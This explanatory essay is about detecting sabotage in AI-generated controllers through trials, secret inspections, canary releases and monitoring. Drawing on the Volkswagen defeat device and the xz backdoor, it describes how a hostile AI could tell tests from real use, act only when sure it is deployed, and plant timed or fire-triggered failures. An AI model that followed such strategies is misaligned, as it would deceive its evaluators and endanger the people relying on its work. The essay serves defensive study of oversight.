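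Contag and colleagues studied the software in a diesel engine computer that Bosch supplied to Volkswagen and other carmakers. They worked from the code and Bosch documents that car enthusiasts had circulated. They couldn't be fully certain the documents were genuine, but the important parts matched the code. Bosch seems to have written the code, and each carmaker then set its own values for the constants in it.

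The part of the software that recognised a test was called the "acoustic condition". When the engine started, the software switched to test mode if the temperatures and air pressure were within set limits. These limits were so wide that most ordinary journeys also began in test mode. The temperatures could be anywhere from −50 to 140 °C, and the air pressure only had to be above 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres.

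The software then checked for signs that no test was taking place. Depending on the settings, it could leave test mode after a certain time or number of engine revolutions. From 2007, it also compared the distance covered with the time since the car began to move. For each expected test, a pair of curves gave the shortest and longest distance the car could have covered at each moment. Later versions had seven pairs. The software switched to road mode after the distance had fallen outside every pair at least once.

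The software then used different settings for fuel injection and, in many versions, for exhaust recirculation, which returns some exhaust gas to the engine. Recirculation reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles in normal use, short of the required 120,000. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

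The device didn't have to recognise tests accurately, because one of its two possible mistakes was much worse than the other. Volkswagen could lose approval to sell the car if the device mistook a test for road driving. The opposite mistake only made the car run cleanly for a while and wore its filter a little faster. The software therefore treated every drive as a test until it detected evidence of real driving, with ε close to zero for the official tests and δ probably high.

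Even a crude sign of real driving can be enough to distinguish it from a test. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that switched to a more polluting fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, and the official tests took place with it off. The company said the richer mixture was meant to fix a stalling problem. It had to pay an $11 million fine and recall the cars.

A random speed profile in the laboratory might have defeated the distance curves, but other differences between the laboratory and the road would have remained. Four versions of Volkswagen's software, apparently from December 2014, also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver has little reason to turn when the car is on rollers. California's regulators were already investigating the company's emissions by then. They would have had to vary the steering as well, or test the car on the road, for a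 random test to be useful.

Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches engine software for pairs of distance curves and compares them with known emissions tests. It found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 software versions. The program detects only triggers that use such curves. A Fiat model used a timer instead, so the researchers had to find it by studying the software themselves.

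Regulators can detect such devices without reading any code by measuring cars outside the official test conditions. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to the University of Michigan. This doesn't show that all of them had hidden test detection, since the carmakers claimed legal exemptions for the conditions in which their emission controls did less. The ICCT (2019), which researches transport emissions, describes tests outside the official procedure in which a Mercedes emitted up to 20 times the limit.

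A difference between laboratory and road readings also doesn't show what caused it. Scientific American reports that Volkswagen admitted what it had done when US regulators refused to certify its 2016 models until it explained the readings. A utility that finds different results on its test rig and its real pumps could likewise withhold acceptance until it gets an explanation, even if its own engineers can't find the trigger.

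### The programs that stopped copying

Volkswagen's engineers designed the trigger, whereas Ofria's self-copying programs acquired one through selection alone. The programs stopped copying in his test environment, whose inputs never changed, and so escaped deletion. Muehlhauser traces the episode to research published in 2001.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the normal environment. This helped, because the programs could no longer recognise a test, but copying rates continued to rise. The programs could run faster, and so copy faster, by performing certain tasks, and they now performed these tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could copy faster afterwards.

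This is the random strategy from the calculations for the pump controller, where the best rate for m tests was 1/(m + 1), or one half for a single test. The anecdote gives one half only as an example and doesn't report the rates that evolved. With ten tests for each mutant, the best rate would fall to 1/11 and the expected benefit to about a seventh of what it was. Ofria could therefore have greatly reduced the problem by repeating the test, but not eliminated it.

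He solved the problem by tracking copying rates from parent to offspring in the normal environment, without a separate test, and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The programs' only cue was the constant inputs, so randomizing the inputs removed it. In another experiment in the same collection, researchers wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. They randomized which objects were poisonous but always alternated food and poison. The best networks ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating, so the researchers had to randomize the order too.

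### What it would cost to fake the situation

Besides responding to a cue that somebody built in or that selection left behind, an AI system can reason about whether its situation is real. *If this were a test, how much would it cost*, a 2026 post by Vojtěch Kovařík and a co-author, describes a hypothetical capable AI system with harmful aims that asks what it would cost to stage its current situation. If the cost is more than any evaluator would spend, the system can conclude that the situation is real. Its best strategy is to behave well by default and act on its own aims only when it has reached that conclusion.

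An evaluator needs only about a minute to write a message offering the AI control of a nuclear arsenal, so the AI should treat such a message as a test. A cyber operation with unrestricted internet access is harder to fake, because the evaluator would have to invent a huge number of documents, accounts and websites and keep them consistent with each other. The AI could look anywhere, and a few contradictions would be enough to make it suspicious.

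The post concludes that recognising real use matters more than recognising tests. Suppose an AI recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves whenever it doesn't recognise one. It will misbehave in about 10 of 1,000 tests and almost certainly fail. Now suppose it misbehaves only when it is certain that it is in real use, and can be certain in only 1% of real cases. It will pass every test and misbehave about 100 times in 10,000 uses. Volkswagen's software similarly assumed it was being tested until something ruled that out. A companion post, *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness*, also argues that recognising tests is mainly a problem if it happens in most of them, whereas recognising real use is a problem even if it happens rarely, as long as some of those cases have high stakes.

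Hiding information only during tests doesn't work. If an AI never has internet access in important tests but always has it in use, the connection shows that the situation is real. Evaluators could withhold access in both, but the AI may then be unable to do its job. *The Argument*, a shorter statement of the case, points out that an AI needs current dates, live data and project details for its work, and that these also reveal real use.

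Evaluators could also add mistakes to real use, so that mistakes would no longer indicate a test. The post rejects this idea because evaluators can copy only the flaws they know about and can't safely falsify information that the task depends on. Showing the AI random inputs doesn't help much either, because it can act only when it is 99.99% sure that it isn't being tested.

Some researchers see the most promise in tests that use real data and real tasks. An AI laboratory could test whether a model sabotages research by giving it some of the laboratory's real research. But testers still have to prevent real consequences, and the AI may notice their precautions. For example, somebody who tests an AI on an old grant proposal has to hide every sign that the deadline has passed. Even an AI that can't tell a test from real use can still misbehave at random, as in the evaluation game of Kovařík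 and colleagues. If testers run N realistic tests before every real use, the odds of catching the AI before it does harm are about N to 1, but they probably won't test before every use.

### Replies to the argument

In the comments on *If this were a test, how much would it cost*, one commenter questions how easily an AI could reach such a conclusion. The commenter suggests that the AI might have to investigate its surroundings more than its task requires, which overseers could treat as a warning. The commenter also finds it easier to make realistic tests of conversations than of agents that use the internet or a computer screen. A reply agrees about investigation in simple tasks, but argues that a difficult task gives the AI so much information that it can learn where it is just by doing the work.

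Another commenter argues that the AI can't know what a test costs because it can't know when the test takes place. Researchers in 2032 could use much cheaper technology to test a model whose training data end in 2026. They could also generate the surroundings as the AI explores them and return the AI to an earlier point whenever it notices a contradiction.

The objection to going back is that a capable AI would constantly notice flaws in a complicated situation. Some would involve events from long before, and sometimes the testers wouldn't know what had made it suspicious. Eventually it might be easier to build the surroundings properly. The objection to future tests is that an AI that takes every apparent chance to seize power would take the real one in 2028, leaving nobody to run the test in 2032. This second objection is weaker because it assumes that a real chance comes first and that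 the attempt succeeds. If the attempt failed and people survived, they could still run the later test and learn from it.

The whole argument depends on the claim that high-stakes tasks contain too much real information to fake. This is a conjecture, and there are no measurements of how the resources needed for a convincing test grow with the difficulty of the task.

### From AI systems to artifacts

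When the artifact is an AI model, the argument applies directly. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) states that models increasingly distinguish tests from deployment and adapt their behaviour. A pump controller can't estimate the consequences of its actions, so the AI that generates it has to do so before commitment, choose a sign of real use and write it into the code.

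This lets the engineers change the trials after the generator has made its choice. If they connect the controller to a real main, the slow echo appears in the trials too, and a controller that depends on it will fail there. They can also easily do what the commenter proposed for AI models. A reset controller doesn't remember the previous attempt, so they can start it thousands of times from the same state and correct the simulation whenever they find a flaw. Because a controller needs only a few readings to do its job, they can withhold the date and the network connection in both trials and service without making it useless.

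If the engineers test the new controller by replaying recorded readings from a real station, it could detect the trial by checking whether the readings match its actions. The pressure in the pipe depends on what the pump has just done, so the recording stops matching if the new controller speeds up the pump a little sooner than the old one did. To avoid this, the engineers need a simulation that responds to the controller, or a real pump.

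The generator still needs only one suitable sign, and it can choose one that would be hard to stage. During a large fire, crews open many hydrants at once and the pressure falls across a whole district. The generator could design a controller that fails only when it detects that pattern. A utility is unlikely to open that many hydrants for a trial, so ε on real equipment would be zero. δ would also be tiny, but each failure would come when people most needed the water. Engineers could expose the failure by simulating a fire, if they think to do so and the simulated pressures are close enough to the real ones to set off the trigger.

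## Unannounced trials

A controller that passes every trial before acceptance may still fail months later. The utility can therefore keep testing the controllers in its pumping stations on secret dates, by taking a pump out of service for an hour and running a few start-ups at each visit.

Keeping an inspection date secret can deter people who are still able to change their conduct. For example, a restaurant may keep its kitchen clean every day because a hygiene inspector might come at any time. Secrecy can also help the inspector detect a fault present during the visit, because nobody has had a chance to hide it.

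Nothing can deter a finished controller. Visits may deter the generator while it is writing the controller's code, but only if it expects them and cares about their result, for example because it wants the utility to accept its next controller. The utility should therefore announce that there will be visits but keep the dates secret. If the generator also writes updates, the prospect of a visit can influence each one. Hiding the dates then also prevents the generator from sending out a clean version the evening before a visit.

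According to *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), inspections deter a violation if the inspected party expects to gain less from it than from obeying the rules. Suppose inspections find a hidden fault with probability p, and the generator loses c if the fault is found and gains 1 if it isn't. The generator is better off without the fault when pc > 1 − p. If p is 10%, c has to be more than 9.

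Nobody knows c for an AI system. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study of visits to nuclear facilities in the European Union, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) point out that practitioners have not estimated such gains and losses even for the facilities' operators. They instead judge a schedule by how soon it reveals a violation, and the utility would be wise to do the same.

### Known dates and random dates

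Suppose the engineers visit a station once every T days on average. They can come exactly every T days, on dates everybody knows, or at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment no matter how recent the last one was. Assume for now that a visit always reveals any fault present.

If a lasting fault begins just after a visit, the engineers find it after T days on average under either schedule. If it begins at a random time, fixed dates are better, because the next visit is T/2 days away on average. With random visits, the average wait is T days whenever the fault begins, and an individual wait can be much longer. If random visits are monthly on average, a lasting fault has a 5% chance of going undetected for more than 90 days.

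A fault that lasts only s days escapes random visits with probability e^(−s/T), so the chance of finding it is

1 − e^(−s/T)

For a three-day fault and monthly visits, that is about 10%. The table compares the two schedules for T = 30.

| Fault | Known dates, every 30 days | Random dates, every 30 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting, begins just after a visit | found after 30 days | found after 30 days on average |
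| Lasting, begins at any time | found after 15 days on average | found after 30 days on average |
| Three days long, at any time | 10% chance of being found | 10% chance of being found |
| Three days long, between known visits | never found | 10% chance of being found |

Random dates do better only in the last row. Valve wear doesn't depend on when the engineers visit, so a utility that worries only about wear should visit at regular intervals. But if a generator has the dates and the controller has a clock, a line or two of code can make the controller fail only between visits. With random dates, the chance that the engineers have caught such a controller grows with each visit. If it misbehaves for three days every month, they have about a 70% chance of catching it within a year.

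These figures are too favourable if the engineers sometimes miss a fault during a visit. If they find only half the faults present at each visit, the effect is the same as visiting half as often. With random monthly visits, they would take 60 days on average to find a lasting fault and would have a 5% chance of finding one that lasts three days.

### One secret visit a year

Testers who choose dates at random must still decide which dates should be more likely. Inspection games are mathematical models of this kind of problem. In von Stengel's (2014) description, an inspector with limited resources checks whether somebody is meeting legal obligations that they have an incentive to violate. Researchers have applied these models to problems such as tax audits, fare evasion and pollution. The field began with arms control in the 1960s, according to the survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von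 Stengel and Zamir, 1995).

Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, considers an inspector who wants to detect a violation as soon as possible using a fixed number of visits that the other side can't observe. In the simplest case, the inspector makes one visit during the year, and both sides know that a full inspection will follow on the last day. The visit reveals any violation that has already begun.

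If the inspector must announce the date, the best choice is the middle of the year. A violation can then last half a year, or about 183 days, if it begins on the first day or just after the visit. Keeping the date secret and drawing it with equal probability from the whole year does not improve the worst case, because a violation that begins on the first day still lasts half a year on average.

To do better, the inspector has to make some dates more likely than others. Measure time in years, let h(t) be the probability density of a visit at time t, and let H(s) be the probability that the visit has taken place by time s. A violation that begins at s then lasts on average

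D(s) = ∫ₛ¹ (t − s)h(t) dt + (1 − s)H(s)

The integral covers the case in which the visit is still to come. The last term covers the case in which the visit is already over and the violation continues until the end of the year. If D were larger for some starting dates than for others, the other side would choose those dates. The inspector therefore makes D constant over the period in which visits are possible, by setting its derivative to zero:

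(1 − s)h(s) − 1 = 0, so h(s) = 1/(1 − s)

The probabilities add up to 1 at s = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the inspector visits within the first 231 days. The last of these days is 2.7 times as likely as the first. D is 1/e of a year, or 134 days. A violation that begins after day 231 lasts less than 134 days because the final inspection ends it. To draw a date, the inspector picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and visits when a fraction 1 − e^(−u) of the year has passed. For u = 0.5, this is day 144.

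The other side can't average more than 134 days, even if it knows exactly how the inspector draws the date. It can reach that average by also acting at random. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) derives, as a special case of its model, a solution in which the other side begins at once with probability 37% and otherwise picks a date within the first 231 days. The utility can therefore publish its method and hide only the date. Avenhaus and colleagues stress that an inspector can benefit from announcing a strategy and committing to it.

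With one visit a year, secrecy reduces the worst average delay by about a quarter, from 183 days to 134. With two, the delay falls from 122 days for evenly spaced known dates to 78 for the best secret ones, by Avenhaus and Krieger's formula. Whether that is soon enough depends on how quickly a violation does harm. For spent nuclear fuel, inspectors have allowed three months, based on how long it takes to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. One secret visit a year exceeds that limit, at 4.4 months on average, and two meet it, at 2.6 months, though a particular violation may go undetected for longer.

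The delay also depends on the quality of the visit. With one secret visit, the average delay rises from 134 days to 221 if the visit misses half the violations present.

### Visits that the controller can notice

All these results assume that the other side doesn't notice the visit. Avenhaus and Krieger also solve the game for an operator who can see the inspector come and go. If there is one visit and it never misses a violation, the operator can toss a coin to decide whether to begin on the first day of the year or wait until the visit is over. If the visit takes place at time t, the violation lasts t years in the first case and 1 − t years in the second. The average is half a year whatever t is, so the inspector would do just as well to announce a visit in the middle of the year.

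A controller may also be able to detect a visit. If the station normally starts its pump once an hour, ten start-ups within an hour are a clear sign. The generator could write a controller that works correctly until it detects such a burst and fails afterwards. The engineers could spread the trial start-ups over several days so that they resemble ordinary ones, but this would leave the station's reliability uncertain for longer.

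They could also make a visit equally likely on every day, including the day after the last one, so that a controller that notices a visit learns nothing about when the next will come. The drawback is that the workload varies. A station with an average of 12 visits a year would have fewer than 9 or more than 15 in about three years out of ten. Picking one random day in each calendar month would fix the number at 12, but a controller that noticed a visit on the 4th could then misbehave until the end of the month.

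An inspector's false alarm can reveal a visit that nobody saw. In Rothenstein and Zamir's model, the operator learns from the false alarm that the year's only visit is over and begins the violation immediately. The effect is small. If 10% of visits to an operator who has done nothing wrong raise a false alarm, and visits never miss a violation, the average delay rises from 134 days to 137.

### Air quality on unmonitored days

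Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, measured how people respond to inspection dates they know in advance. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep fine particles in the air below a national limit. Many monitoring sites sample only once every six days, which costs about half as much as daily sampling, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year ahead. Nothing else that affects pollution is likely to follow a six-day cycle, so a regular difference between monitored and unmonitored days suggests that people are responding to the schedule.

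The monitors can't measure pollution on days when they are off, so Zou used satellite measurements of particles in the air above them. The data cover 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, and about the same on all five unmonitored days of the cycle. There was no such gap around sites that sampled every day. At 490 sites that closed, the gap had been about 2.1%. It disappeared after the closure because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days, which suggests that people had been cutting pollution on those days rather than moving it to others.

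The gap was more than 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and almost zero when the air had been clean. Local governments know last month's readings, which individual factories rarely do. Zou therefore examined 6,232 public warnings that asked people to drive less and save energy, and found that governments were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Large gaps were also more common where many people worked in wood-product manufacturing, an industry with a lot of spare capacity that may find it easy to shift production by a day.

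The 1.6% gap is a poor guide to what an artifact might do, because it depended on many people cutting their emissions for a day, and most of them had little reason to. A controller can change its behaviour completely on chosen dates with no extra effort. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, perhaps because frequent cuts are a nuisance for factories. But doubling the number of known dates would not stop a controller with the calendar in its code from changing its behaviour on those dates.

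Zou sees practical problems with choosing the dates at random instead. Staff have to plan the field and laboratory work that the samples require. A schedule drawn at the start of the year might also leak to polluters, since the local governments that would receive it seem to be helping to avoid detection. The utility has a similar problem if its engineers need the supplier's technicians to open the station for them.

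Secret dates also achieve little if the inspected party controls the instruments. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters showing this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

### Hospitals during surprise inspections

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. Each inspection lasts about a week, and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. It used records from Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, for 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012.

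Of the 244,787 patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the 1,462,339 admitted in the surrounding weeks. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93% during inspections and 6.41% otherwise, an adjusted gap of 0.38 points (0.03 to 0.74).

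Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. But when the researchers assigned inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the real difference for all hospitals was larger than 99.5% of the differences those random dates produced. The two groups of patients were also similar, and the number of admissions did not change, which makes it less likely that hospitals turned away difficult cases.

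It is unclear what the staff did differently. The researchers found no significant change in *Clostridium difficile*, a common hospital infection, or in other safety measures they checked. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, Harvard Medical School's account of the study, that the improvement faded soon after the inspectors left. The researchers suspect that staff were more attentive because they knew somebody was watching.

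If the threat of a surprise visit had made hospitals do their best every week, care should have been no better during inspections. So deterrence was at most partial, and the inspectors saw somewhat better care than patients usually get. We can't tell from the study whether the threat also improved care in ordinary weeks, because every hospital in it was subject to surprise visits. Finding out would require a comparison with hospitals that knew their inspection dates or had no inspections.

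The hospitals could not prepare for a particular week, but they could respond once the inspectors arrived. Similarly, a controller that recognises a trial can respond to it, even if its date was secret.

### Failures that have not happened yet

Engineers can find a fault during a visit only from what the controller does while they are there. Likewise, the inspector in the inspection games detects a violation only if it began before the visit. A controller written to burst a pipe at its 5,000th start contains the fault from the first day but works correctly at every visit before that start. Because the failure takes only a moment, s in the formula for random visits is practically zero, and so is the chance of finding the fault.

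The engineers might happen to run the 5,000th start themselves. If they visit 12 times a year and start the pump 10 times per visit, and the pump starts 10,000 times in that year, the chance of this is about 1.2%. The pipe may still burst, but the engineers will be there to close a valve. Otherwise the failure happens in service, and the next visit is too late to prevent it.

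## Canary deployments

The engineers can limit how many stations have a new controller when something goes wrong, even though they can't be at every station when a controller reaches its 5,000th start. The utility installs the new controller on 5 of its 200 pumps and keeps the old one on the other 195 as a control group. If the new controller does as well as the old one, the engineers install it on more pumps in stages. If it does worse, they put the old one back.

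### Comparing, widening and rolling back

Google uses this procedure for its online services. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty new version that fails on 20% of requests. If every user gets it at once, 20% of all requests fail until engineers fix it. If only 5% of the traffic goes to the new version, 1% of all requests fail. Engineers who watch only the total may not notice the extra 1% among the usual errors, so they have to record each version's failures separately.

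They also have to compare the versions over the same period. Google warns against replacing the old version completely and comparing results before and after, because usage may differ between weekdays and weekends. In a dry week all 200 pumps work harder, and only the pumps still running the old controller can show how much of a rise in pressure surges is due to the weather.

Google recommends choosing a few measures that closely reflect problems for users, perhaps no more than a dozen, and setting acceptable limits for each. The limits should be strict enough to catch bad releases without stopping good ones. The first stage should be small and test for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes. Later stages, with more users, can include measures that vary more.

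The control group is less useful if the canary affects it. When an old pump and a new one feed the same main, a surge from the new pump raises the pressure at both, so the comparison may show no difference. Google therefore advises also checking results against fixed standards. For the utility, one such standard is the maximum pressure the pipe can withstand.

Rolling back prevents further failures but doesn't repair damage already done, such as a burst pipe. Google's calculation has a similar limit, since it counts failed requests but not incidents such as data leaks. When a failure could cause that kind of harm, even a canary of 5 pumps may be too large.

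### Testing in real use

A canary pump supplies real customers, so everything its controller senses is real, including the echo from the main. The trial takes place during actual use by these first customers, so there is no staged environment that could reveal the test.

Google's reasons for using canaries concern accidental faults, but they also apply here. Test environments never match real service exactly. Artificial traffic can run most of a program's code without recreating the conditions that build up in use, and on a billing system it might charge real customers. Engineers can instead copy live traffic to the new version and discard its responses. For a pump controller, though, copied live readings have the same flaw as recorded ones, because they soon stop matching the new version's commands.

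There is little evidence on how many faults canaries catch. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports the navigation company Waze's own estimate that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. The estimate concerns ordinary mistakes, not sabotage.

Anthropic put the AI-written version of Bun into real use before its general release. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner's statement that Claude Code had used it since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed", and found signs of it in his own copy. The lack of complaints is encouraging about faults that annoy users, but it is weak evidence about faults they can't see.

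### Failing separately or together

Suppose a larger utility, with 4,000 pumps, puts the new controller on 100 of them. If each has an independent 2% chance of failing during the trial week, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

With 5 pumps, the chance is only 10% in one week, and it takes 20 weeks to reach 87%.

Independence is a strong assumption for software. All 100 pumps run the same program, so they behave differently only when their circumstances differ. Suppose the controllers all fail during a cold spell and at no other time, and a cold spell occurs in 2% of weeks. Each pump still has a 2% chance of failing in a given week, but the canary has only a 2% chance of showing any failure. If the first cold spell comes after the full release, 4,000 pumps fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

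The table shows the chance that a canary reveals at least one failure.

| How the pumps fail | 100 pumps for 1 week | 5 pumps for 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 2% chance each week | 87% | 87% |
| All together, in 2% of weeks | 2% | 33% |
| All together, on a fixed date a year away | 0% | 0% |

Adding pumps to a canary helps detect only failures that occur independently in each pump. Running it for more weeks also helps detect failures with a shared cause that comes and goes, but no canary can catch a failure set for a date after it ends. A hostile AI that can give its controller a clock would choose that kind of failure.

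The 87% figure also depends on stopping the release after a single failure. If the old controller fails on 1% of pumps each week, the engineers should expect about one failure among 100 pumps even if the new controller is just as good. If they instead rolled back after two failures, they would stop a controller with a 2% failure rate about 60% of the time, and one just as good as the old controller about 26% of the time. A canary of this size is much better at detecting a severe fault than a doubling of a low failure rate.

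### The CrowdStrike update

A common-cause failure is easy to catch if it happens immediately. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a configuration update that crashed customers' Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the company's software. An update could set conditions on 21 pieces of data, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. This did no harm while the 21st condition was a wildcard, which accepts any value, because the program then didn't look for the missing item. The 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard there, and so did four updates that worked normally in March and April. One of the July updates required a particular value for the 21st item, so the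 program tried to read an item that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, but it didn't do this with configuration updates. The faulty version went through a staged release in February, when nothing set off the fault. A later configuration update set it off.

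A canary would almost certainly have caught the July update. Computers with the update crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of routine event, so testing it on a few computers would probably have revealed the problem within minutes. CrowdStrike has since added a canary stage, followed by successively larger groups with a wait after each. The company's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), published less than three weeks after the crash, lists this work as completed.

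The fault went unnoticed for more than four months because no earlier update happened to use the 21st item. CrowdStrike cites the success of those updates as one of its reasons for trusting the July update, but that success was weak evidence because none of them had run the code that failed.

Rolling back the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but it could not restart those that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were online again.

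### How a canary differs from full use

A staged release can also miss a fault if the condition that triggers it arises only after the rollout. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to the system that checks customers' quotas on its cloud services. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), the change went out region by region, but the faulty code never ran during the rollout because it needed a policy change to trigger it (the rollout is also discussed in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, 2025). That policy change came on 12 June and caused errors for customers of several Google services.

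Google's report also says that the new code had no feature flag, a switch that lets engineers install code and turn it on later. With a flag, Google could have activated the feature in one region and tried a policy change there. Similarly, the utility shouldn't count a pump as tested just because the new controller is installed on it. If the controller has a special routine for power cuts, the engineers should make sure a canary pump goes through one before they widen the release.

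The choice of pumps matters too. If 20 of the 200 stations have old, fragile pipes, 5 pumps picked at random will all come from other stations about 59% of the time. Volunteers may be even less representative, since a station manager who offers to try a new controller probably has a modern station and attentive staff. The engineers could sort the stations by type and draw at least one at random from each type.

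Other faults depend on scale. Google notes that performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at a quiet time may miss them. Many copies can also cause trouble together even if none of them malfunctions. After a power cut, 5 controllers that restart their pumps immediately may cause no trouble, but 200 doing so at once could overload the electricity supply or send a surge through the whole network. Widening the deployment in stages helps because the trouble may appear in a milder form at 50 pumps than at 200.

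A hostile generator could exploit such differences. If the controllers exchange messages, it could write a controller that fails only when most of its neighbours run the same version. The engineers can prevent this by keeping the controllers from learning which version other stations have. It is harder to hide the passage of time from a controller that counts its own starts.

### The xz backdoor

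In the xz Utils case, the maker deliberately hid a fault. xz Utils is a compression program whose code many Linux systems also load into the program that handles remote logins. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to xz Utils for more than two years and became a maintainer. On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would let the attacker run commands on other people's computers without logging in.

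Linux distributions, which bundle the operating system with thousands of programs, often send new versions to volunteers first. Debian added the backdoored version to its "unstable" branch on 26 February and its "testing" branch on 5 March, and the version also reached the Fedora 40 beta. This was a staged release, though without a formal control group or agreed measures.

On 28 March, the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund reported the backdoor privately to Debian and other distributors. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, measured a failed login at 0.807 seconds with the backdoor and 0.299 without it. He explained in a comment on the news site LWN, andresfreund's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), that he first noticed the login program using a surprising amount of processor time, although people often say he noticed the slow login. He was measuring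 the speed of some software at the time and wanted the computer to be otherwise idle. He traced the processor use to the compression code and then remembered an odd error from automated tests a few weeks earlier. He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences".

In *XZ Utils Backdoor*, Schneier (2024) also calls the discovery lucky and says it came weeks before the code would have entered Debian and Red Hat Linux. The early releases had given people about a month to notice a problem before most users were exposed. But the procedure did not require the measurement that led Freund to the backdoor, and without him the code might well have reached the stable versions.

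The backdoor was designed to avoid investigation. It stayed inactive under some debugging tools or when certain settings typical of a person working at a terminal were present. None of the conditions that Freund found distinguished a volunteer's computer from an ordinary server, so the backdoor did its slow preparatory work on both, and early users could detect this side effect. The harm itself had not yet occurred, because it required a command from the attacker, and nobody has seen such a command.

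A canary with a control group would have made detection depend less on luck. Google recommends measuring response time, and comparing login times would have revealed the extra half second on the first day. Counts of crashes or failed logins might not have revealed the backdoor. An attacker who expected the comparison could have tried to make the backdoor faster.

An earlier warning came on 4 March, when a memory-checking tool began to report errors in the backdoor's code on Red Hat systems. Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March, which Cox describes as an effective misdirection, and the next day changed the backdoor itself to remove the errors. Jia Tan also urged a Fedora developer to adopt the new version and later asked Ubuntu to do the same. A generator still available after handover could likewise explain away a strange reading or press the utility to widen the release sooner. The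 engineers should find the cause of the reading without relying on the generator, and start any corrected controller on the first 5 pumps again.

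## Monitoring after acceptance

Once the new controller runs on all 200 pumps, the utility has no old ones left to compare it with. The engineers can still record every start-up and look for a change from earlier results. But the controller is now doing real work, so monitoring can only limit the damage from a failure. If harm builds up at a rate of r a day, and the engineers need d days to notice it and another a days to replace the controller, the total harm is

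r × (d + a)

Keeping the old controller ready to reinstall reduces *a*. The engineers have less control over *d*, because a monitor that reacts faster also raises more false alarms. The formula leaves out whether anyone can undo the harm.

### How quickly a monitor can notice a change

Suppose 1% of start-ups normally fail, in the mild sense that the pump doesn't reach its speed and the controller has to try again. One day the rate rises to 2%. A single failed start says little about this, since some starts failed before. Statisticians call the problem of noticing such a shift as early as possible quickest change detection, and the standard method is Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The monitor keeps a score that starts at zero and changes after every start-up by the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the result at the new rate divided by its probability at the old rate:

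failed start: ln(0.02/0.01) = +0.693

successful start: ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.010

The score never drops below zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. About 68 successes cancel one failure. At a failure rate of 1%, the score falls by an average of 0.0031 per start-up and keeps returning to zero. At 2%, it rises by an average of 0.0039 per start-up and climbs toward the threshold.

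A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. If nobody can assign probabilities to the date of the change, the probability of a false alarm isn't well defined, as the survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains. Engineers therefore specify γ, the average number of start-ups between false alarms. The statistician Gary Lorden, whose early work on the subject grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) in *Beyond boundaries*, found how short the delay can be when γ is large. He measured it for the worst possible starting date and the worst possible record before that date, which suits a generator that can choose when its controller begins to fail. The shortest average delay is then about

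ln γ / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence each observation adds after the change. Here it equals the average gain in the score, 0.0039. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition that the monitor must collect ln γ units of evidence before raising an alarm, and each observation adds D units.

If the engineers accept one false alarm per million start-ups, ln γ is 13.8 and the formula gives a delay of about 3,500 start-ups. During that delay, the pump has about 35 more failures than it would have had at the old rate. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 590 start-ups to the delay and about 6 more extra failures.

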